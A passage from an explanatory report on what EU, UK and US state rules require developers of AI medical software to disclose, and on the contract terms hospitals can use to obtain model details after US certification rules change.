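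ONC did drop another part of the proposal, the removal of all 13 privacy and security criteria, after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were especially worried, because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. The same argument applies to model cards, which these providers would also be least able to require by contract.

### The European Union

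EU law also requires manufacturers to disclose more to regulators than to buyers. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer's technical file must cover the device's design, risk analysis, software testing and clinical evidence. The instructions for use must give hospitals the device's intended purpose, patients and users, its performance and its remaining risks. Neither list mentions training data, because the regulation covers all kinds of medical devices.

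Under the regulation, a manufacturer must give its software a new device identifier if a change affects the original performance, the safety, the intended use or the interpretation of data. The regulation lists a modified algorithm as an example of such a change. For bug fixes and security patches, the manufacturer only has to change the part of the identification code that tracks minor revisions.

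The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI medical devices that an independent body must check. These duties generally don't apply to devices that manufacturers certify themselves.

| Fact | Technical file, for authorities | Instructions for use, for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Model type | General logic, main design choices and architecture | No separate item |
| Version | The version and its relation to earlier ones | Changes that the developer planned in advance |
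| Training data | Where the data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them | Relevant information about the data, "when appropriate" |
| Performance | Test methods, measures and signed, dated reports | Accuracy and, when appropriate, results for particular groups |
| Limits | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | Known circumstances that may create risks |

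The words "when appropriate" allow developers to tell hospitals little about training data. The instructions would still contain more than many FDA summaries, because developers must report accuracy.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but amendments to the Act in 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. The duties may still change before then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider revision of the device rules that would stop most of the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices.

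The public sees only a small part of this because technical files are confidential. Manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, and most AI software is in neither group. The main registration modules of EUDAMED, the EU's device database, became compulsory in May 2026, so the gaps Fehr and colleagues found there should now close. But a registration entry identifies a product without describing its training data.

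The AI Act sets a separate duty for LLMs. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training content. Companies with models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The summary describes types of data and main sources, so it won't show whether a particular set of exam questions was in the training data. But it gives researchers something to cite where they previously had to write "unknown". Developers must also give technical information to companies that build products on their models, which could help a medical software firm complete its own regulatory file.

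### The United Kingdom and US states

British device law requires a technical file and instructions for use, but it doesn't list AI-specific facts that developers must disclose. In England, suppliers of health software to the National Health Service must also follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0129. It requires them to record the hazards they identified and how they reduced them, and to give the buyer a safety report. A hospital can learn from the report what the supplier thinks could go wrong, but the standard doesn't require a description of the training data.

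Several US states require healthcare providers to tell patients about some uses of AI. Since January 2025, California clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to include a notice saying so and explain how to reach a person. They don't need the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Texas requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment, normally by the time it begins.

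These notices disclose that AI was involved, but not which model was used or how well it works. Only the hospital or the developer could supply those details, and the state laws don't require them to. A patient who reads "AI helped to write this message" knows to ask about the AI, but is otherwise no better able to judge the message.

California has gone further on training data. Since January 2026, a state law has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a general description of their training data online. The law covers general-purpose LLMs that doctors and patients use, though it isn't specific to medicine.

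When a government agency is the customer, the public can sometimes get more information through freedom-of-information law. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained in a lawsuit about a Medicare pilot. Companies in the pilot use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. This doesn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong about the requests approved only after review, since it may have been designed to pass unclear cases to a person. But without the lawsuit, nobody outside the programme could have asked whether it was wrong. Such laws usually don't cover a private hospital's records.

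### What a hospital can still get by contract

Developers can still provide model cards under HTI-5. Those that sell certified software have already built the screens and written the text, and some may keep them because customers like them. But from 28 December, a hospital can count on getting the information only if its contract requires it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and to ask for them again with every model update.

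CHAI's voluntary model card is a practical starting point. It has fields for the version, release date, model type, any underlying foundation model, intended use, development data, known risks and test results. These include two important facts that the federal list omitted. The developer fills in the card, so a completed one doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has checked it.

A hospital that copied either list would still miss some of the facts that caused trouble in earlier cases. These additional terms would cover them:

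| Contract term | What it would protect against |
|---|---|
| The exact version, with notice before any change | Relying on test results for a model that the developer has since replaced |
| The reference standard, and which predictions counted in the test | A score that includes predictions made after doctors had already acted |
| The table of counts at the recommended threshold | An AUROC that says nothing about how many false alarms staff will get |
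| The right to run the tool silently on local patients before using it | Results that vary from one hospital to another |
| The model's output for each local case, in a form the hospital can export | Being unable to recalculate the developer's figures |
| The right to publish the results | Other hospitals having to repeat the same test |

Developers may resist the last term, because a poor result at one hospital could cost them sales at others. They may also refuse to describe training data they consider a trade secret, or be unable to describe it because their product runs on another company's LLM. A hospital could then ask for the information in confidence, or at least for a written statement that the developer doesn't have it.

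Large health systems can probably get most of these terms. A rural hospital with only one possible supplier may have to accept a standard contract, and is less likely to have the staff to test a tool itself. Buying software jointly with other hospitals could help with both problems, since the group could negotiate one set of disclosures and pool its patients for a single test.
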